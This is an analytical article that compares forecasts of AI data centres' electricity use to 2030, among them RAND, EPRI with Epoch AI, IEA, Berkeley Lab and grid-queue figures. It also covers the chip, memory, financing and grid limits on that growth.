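Forecasts of AI's electricity use in 2030 start from a present level that is uncertain by a factor of about two, and they also depend on assumptions about growth. Some forecasters extend past growth in computing power and divide by gains in efficiency. Others model the servers manufacturers expect to ship, or add up the data centres companies plan to build. The results are hard to compare because some cover only AI or only the United States, and some are in gigawatts of capacity while others are in terawatt-hours of energy.

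### Extending the trend

Annual growth in power demand equals growth in compute divided by growth in efficiency, with each expressed as a multiple, so a trend forecast needs only a starting level and two growth rates. The AI chips sold by about September 2026 could draw roughly 50 GW at full load, including cooling. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of growth in compute capacity range from 2.6-fold to 3.4-fold a year. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, power grows 1.9-fold a year at the lower rate and 2.4-fold at the higher one. The last column of the table assumes that sales stop growing, so each year adds the same 22.5 GW as the year to September 2026.

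| September | Compute grows 3.4-fold a year | Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Sales stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 GW | 50 GW | 50 GW |
| 2027 | 121 GW | 93 GW | 73 GW |
| 2028 | 295 GW | 172 GW | 95 GW |
| 2029 | 716 GW | 320 GW | 118 GW |
| 2030 | 1,740 GW | 595 GW | 140 GW |

The two growth rates give answers that differ threefold after four years, and neither is believable for 2030. For comparison, all US power plants together can generate about 1,300 GW. According to the IEA's 2026 update, an advanced AI data centre costs $40 to 50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so building at even the slower rate would cost $22 to 27 trillion over four years. Growth will have to slow well before 2030, and forecasters disagree mostly about how soon.

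*How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, gives the highest of the main forecasts. It estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with Epoch AI, takes 10 GW as the world's AI capacity in 2025 and projects it forward in four ways.

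| What EPRI extends | Growth per year | World AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia compute in use, divided by efficiency gains | 64% (capacity) | 120 GW |
| Chip production, if manufacturers expand aggressively | 70% (capacity) | 140 GW |
| Cloud companies' spending, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% (spending) | 100 GW |
| The same spending, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts it | 5% (spending) | 60 GW |

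EPRI assumes that half of this capacity will be in the United States, which gives its main result of more than 50 GW there by 2030.

RAND also used growth of 70% a year, but its total is more than twice EPRI's 140 GW, mostly because the two forecasts have different starting dates. RAND estimated 10.7 GW for the beginning of 2025, while EPRI treated 10 GW as the level for the whole year and so allowed one year less of growth. The chip count supports RAND's date, since it gives about 11 GW for January 2025 and about 18 GW for August, when EPRI published its paper.

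In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that AI data centres in the United States could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, twice the figure EPRI gave eleven months earlier. He also wrote that data centre power requirements have been doubling every year, but the 100 GW figure doesn't extend that trend. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute, so 100 GW there would mean roughly 140 GW worldwide. The world's AI chips would need that much by 2030 if annual sales stopped growing now.

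The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected compute rather than power in April 2025, alongside its *AI 2027* scenario. It expected growth of 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, the total would reach about 34 million in September 2026. Epoch AI's data suggest that companies had sold about 40 million H100e by then, of which about 32 million were running, so the forecast has been accurate to date.

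Forecasts of the power needed for a single training run are separate from forecasts of total demand, though news reports sometimes mix the two. They also require a growth rate for the length of runs, because a longer run spreads the same computation over more days and needs less power. EPRI assumes that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency by 33 to 52% and the length of runs by 10 to 20%. Dividing the growth factor for compute by those for efficiency and run length gives power growth of 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI concluded that the largest run in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 GW.

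### Modelling the servers

The IEA extends its model of today's data centres by adding the servers that the industry expects to ship over the next five years. In 2025, the IEA projected that all data centres worldwide would use 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of global electricity. The 2026 update raised this to 950 TWh. The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the projected growth, with use rising from 2024 by about 240 TWh in the United States and 175 TWh in China.

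In the IEA's forecast for 2030, AI-focused data centres use about 465 TWh of the 950 TWh used by all data centres, three times as much as in 2025. That is an average of 53 GW, which is low for the number of chips likely to be running. Even if chip sales stopped growing now, the chips running in mid-2030 could draw about 129 GW at full load. They would use 620 TWh a year at an average of 55% of full load, and would match the IEA's figure at only 41%.

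In its 2026 update, the IEA expects shipments of AI chips to rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and companies to add around 20 GW of AI servers in 2030. The chips sold in the year to September 2026 needed about 14 GW of servers. Since the IEA expects sales to keep growing, the difference must come from its assumptions about how heavily companies will use their servers, how soon they will retire old ones, or how many chips they own today.

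The IEA projects data centre electricity use in 2035 under four cases. Data centres use about 1,200 TWh in the Base Case, about 970 TWh in the High Efficiency Case, and over 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off Case, in which companies adopt AI faster and supply problems ease. In the Headwinds Case, slow adoption and local bottlenecks hold demand at around 700 TWh.

Berkeley Lab's 2024 study, which also used a server model, forecast that American data centres, including those not used for AI, would use 6.7 to 12% of the country's electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. EPRI's paper converts this forecast into two capacity ranges, 45 to 90 GW and 74 to 132 GW, without explaining the difference. If total American electricity use stayed at its 2023 level of about 4,000 TWh, 12% would be an average of 55 GW, which is a load factor of 61% at 90 GW of capacity and 42% at 132 GW.

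*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses GCAM, a model of the whole energy system, and projects that AI data centres in the United States will use about 420 TWh in 2030. The IEA's numbers imply almost exactly the same total for all American data centres, not just those used for AI, so the two forecasts don't agree. The GCAM result depends heavily on efficiency. When the researchers assumed rapid efficiency gains, projected demand fell so low that they considered the result implausible and kept it only as a stress test.

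### Adding up plans and grid requests

Forecasters can also list the data centres that companies have announced and estimate how many will open. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) does this for the leading AI operators, with three scenarios for how fast they add sites up to 2030. It calls the result consistent with the IEA's forecast of 945 TWh. But the IEA's figure also covers data centres run by banks, governments and small companies, so a matching forecast for the leading AI operators alone implies a higher total.

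MishTalk's blog post *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?* quotes a December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast that data centre power demand, presumably in the United States, will reach 106 GW in 2035. That was 36% more than the research firm had forecast seven months earlier. In the meantime, it had added many new projects to its tracker, and they were larger than earlier ones.

Utilities get their information from the companies that ask to connect to the grid. According to *AI for AI* (2026), grid operators and utilities in Texas and across the Midwest, Southeast and Southwest expect data centres to raise peak demand by 20 to 40% or more over the next decade. In 2025, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecast 33 GW of new demand from AI data centres.

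The IEA's 2026 update reports that large customers, about three-quarters of them data centres, were asking ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 63 GW in December 2024. These requests grew to 130 GW by April 2025 and to over 230 GW by January 2026. The January 2026 total is more than 2.5 times Texas's record demand of 85 GW, and more than four times what every AI chip sold by September 2026 could draw at full load.

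Developers who request power from a utility don't always build the data center. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains that some developers apply to several utilities for the same project and withdraw the applications that move slowly or cost too much. Others lose their financing, run into construction problems or use less power than they requested.

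Much of a queue can be speculative. The utility AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after it imposed extra requirements on data centre applicants in 2025. If the Texas queue shrank by the same proportion, about 100 GW would remain, still more than the state's record demand. Utilities can discourage speculative applications by requiring deposits or using "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for the power it reserved even if it doesn't use it.

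### The main forecasts compared

| Forecast | Published | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | February 2025 | World, AI only | 68 GW by 2027, 327 GW by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | World, AI compute | 100 million H100e in December 2027 |
| IEA | April 2026 | World, all data centres | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| IEA | April 2026 | World, AI-focused data centres | about 465 TWh in 2030 |
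| EPRI with Epoch AI | August 2025 | United States, AI only | over 50 GW by 2030 |
| Ostrovsky for Epoch AI | July 2026 | United States, AI only | 100 GW by 2030 |
| *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* | March 2026 | United States, AI only | 420 TWh in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab | December 2024 | United States, all data centres | 6.7–12% of electricity in 2028 |

At 55% of maximum power, RAND's 327 GW would use about 1,600 TWh a year. That is more than three times the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres and well above its total for all data centres. Ostrovsky's 100 GW would use about 480 TWh, more than the IEA expects all American data centres to use.

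Most revisions have been upward. In May 2024, EPRI forecast that data centres might use up to 9.1% of American electricity by 2030. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) reports that EPRI's 2026 range is 9 to 17%. The 2024 forecast allowed for growth of at most 15% a year, close to the average since 2018, but growth in 2025 was 22% according to Berkeley Lab's model.

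*The IEA Weighs in*, an article by a former State Department official who reviewed the IEA's 2025 report, finds only one significant revision in the 2026 update, which lowered the Lift-Off Case for the next few years. Spending and project plans had surged, but the IEA judged that shortages of equipment and grid connections would hold back construction.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, gives an early forecast of about 21 GW for AI data centres in 2025. This appears to be RAND's figure of 10.7 GW at the start of the year plus the 10 GW that RAND expected companies to add. Epoch AI later estimated that the chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw 30 GW, and that those probably running could draw about 24 GW. By that estimate, the forecast was slightly low for running chips and about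 30% low for chips sold. Forecasting 2025 was easier than forecasting 2030, because the forecast covered less than a year and companies had probably already ordered many of the chips.

Other forecasts have also been cautious. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes RAND's view that training could demand up to 1 GW at one location by 2028. Two American sites had passed 1 GW by late 2026, though no developer is known to have used a whole site of that size for one training run. *Projecting the Electricity Demand Growth of Generative AI Large Language Models*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, forecast that GPUs would account for 4% of American electricity sales by 2027. The chip count implies that AI used about 170 TWh worldwide in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. If 72% of that was in the United States, AI used about 3%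 of the country's electricity and should reach or come close to 4% in 2027.

Earlier forecasts overestimated electricity demand. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the digital economy could be using half of America's electricity within a decade. Data centres used less than 2% of it in 2014. In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler published a worst case in which communication technology, including data centres, used 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. The IEA now expects data centres to use about 3% in 2030.

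These forecasters extended rapid growth without allowing enough for efficiency. Companies moved to larger data centres and learned to run many programs on one server instead of leaving several servers nearly idle. Forecasters in the American north-west made the same mistake in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when they assumed that electricity demand would keep growing by 7% a year, as it had for two decades. The Washington Public Power System began building five nuclear plants and finished one. In 1983, it announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds, and some customers are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

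The efficiency savings that made earlier forecasts of internet electricity use too high would be hard to repeat. Lowering PUE from 2 to 1.1 cuts a data centre's electricity use by 45%, but lowering it from 1.1 to the minimum of 1 saves only 9%. Large AI developers already keep their chips busy, so they have fewer idle machines to eliminate. AI chips keep getting more efficient, but developers have so far used the gains to train larger models and run longer tasks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that American electricity use has risen by more than 4% since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, more than in the previous 15 years, though data centres account for only part of this.

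That argument holds only if demand for AI keeps growing faster than efficiency. The energy needed per task is falling so fast that electricity use could level off quickly if people stopped finding new uses for AI. AI has had two "winters" in which funding and interest collapsed. Koomey and colleagues wrote their 2025 guide partly in response to headlines about "explosive" demand, and the record of forecasts before 2023 justifies their caution. Forecasts made since then have mostly been too low, but that record covers only a few years.

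### What could slow the growth

Chip production is the firmest limit in the short term. de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, treated packaging capacity at the chip manufacturer TSMC as the main bottleneck. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, has since become scarce too, and IEA researchers expect the shortage to last at least through the end of 2027. The IEA's 2026 update cites analysts who estimate that memory factories can supply at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until then. The chips sold in the year to September 2026 needed about 14 GW of servers, and at the recent growth rate of 1.9-fold a year, the next year's chips would need about 26 GW. If the analysts are right, this trend will reach the memory limit in 2027.

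Chip supply is also a useful check on grid forecasts, because it limits how much power data centres can use. In a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, London Economics International (2025) added up the load forecasts of American grid operators, divided by the power needed per chip, and compared the resulting number of chips with what the world's factories could produce. According to CIO Dive, a trade news site, the consultants concluded that the United States would need 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, which they called unrealistic. The United States received 78% of the AI compute supplied in the first half of 2026, so a 90% share is more plausible than the consultants suggested, although it would leave very little for other countries.

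Companies could also run short of money. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and IEA researchers expect a further 75% rise in 2026. The full update estimates that this spending will absorb almost all the cash these companies generate in 2026, so they are borrowing more. It projects global data centre investment of $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030. At the IEA's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for 78 to 98 GW, roughly what companies would add in four years if sales stopped growing.

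Reaching the 327 GW that RAND forecasts would cost another $11 to 14 trillion on top of today's data centres. Companies would have to increase their spending by around 70% each year until 2030, from about $715 billion in 2026. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that adding 84 GW in the United States would cost $2.35 trillion, or about $28 billion per gigawatt. At that price, reaching RAND's total would still cost nearly $8 trillion. Investors will provide this much money only if AI earns far more than it does now.

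Of the limits on AI compute, electricity supply takes the longest to expand. Developers can build a data centre in two to three years, but *The IEA Weighs in* lists waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Grid connections take five to ten years in many places, according to the IEA's 2026 update. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, estimates that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while forecasters expect American generation to grow by only 30 GW.

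Developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own power. American companies have proposed most of the 70 GW of on-site capacity planned at data centres worldwide, but builders have started on only 5.6 GW. IEA researchers expect 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. They also calculate that a site has to install 30 to 70% extra generating capacity, because its demand varies and turbines sometimes fail. Ostrovsky expects supply to catch up anyway, because a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power, which is cheap by comparison. This suggests that a lack of electricity would more often delay projects and raise their cost than stop them.

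RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that regulatory reforms could free 92 to 297 GW of American capacity by 2030. The largest share, 65 to 130 GW, would come from faster and cheaper grid connections, including new generators at existing sites that don't use their full connection. Faster permits would add 16 to 54 GW, and better use of backup generators and other on-site power would add 11 to 106 GW. The top of the range assumes that almost everything goes well, and RAND warns that each reform depends on the others.

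Grid companies size their systems for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could accommodate 76 GW of new data centres if they partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The lost computing time would cost little, but operators would have to pause or move work at short notice without disrupting customers or damaging a training run. EPRI notes that companies can send some users' requests to data centres in other regions, which is harder to do with a large training run.

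Batteries could cover part of the gap, and IEA researchers think data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Operators need them anyway, because the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Flexible data centres would use almost as much electricity over the year as inflexible ones but would get connected sooner, so if flexibility works, it should raise their total electricity use in 2030.
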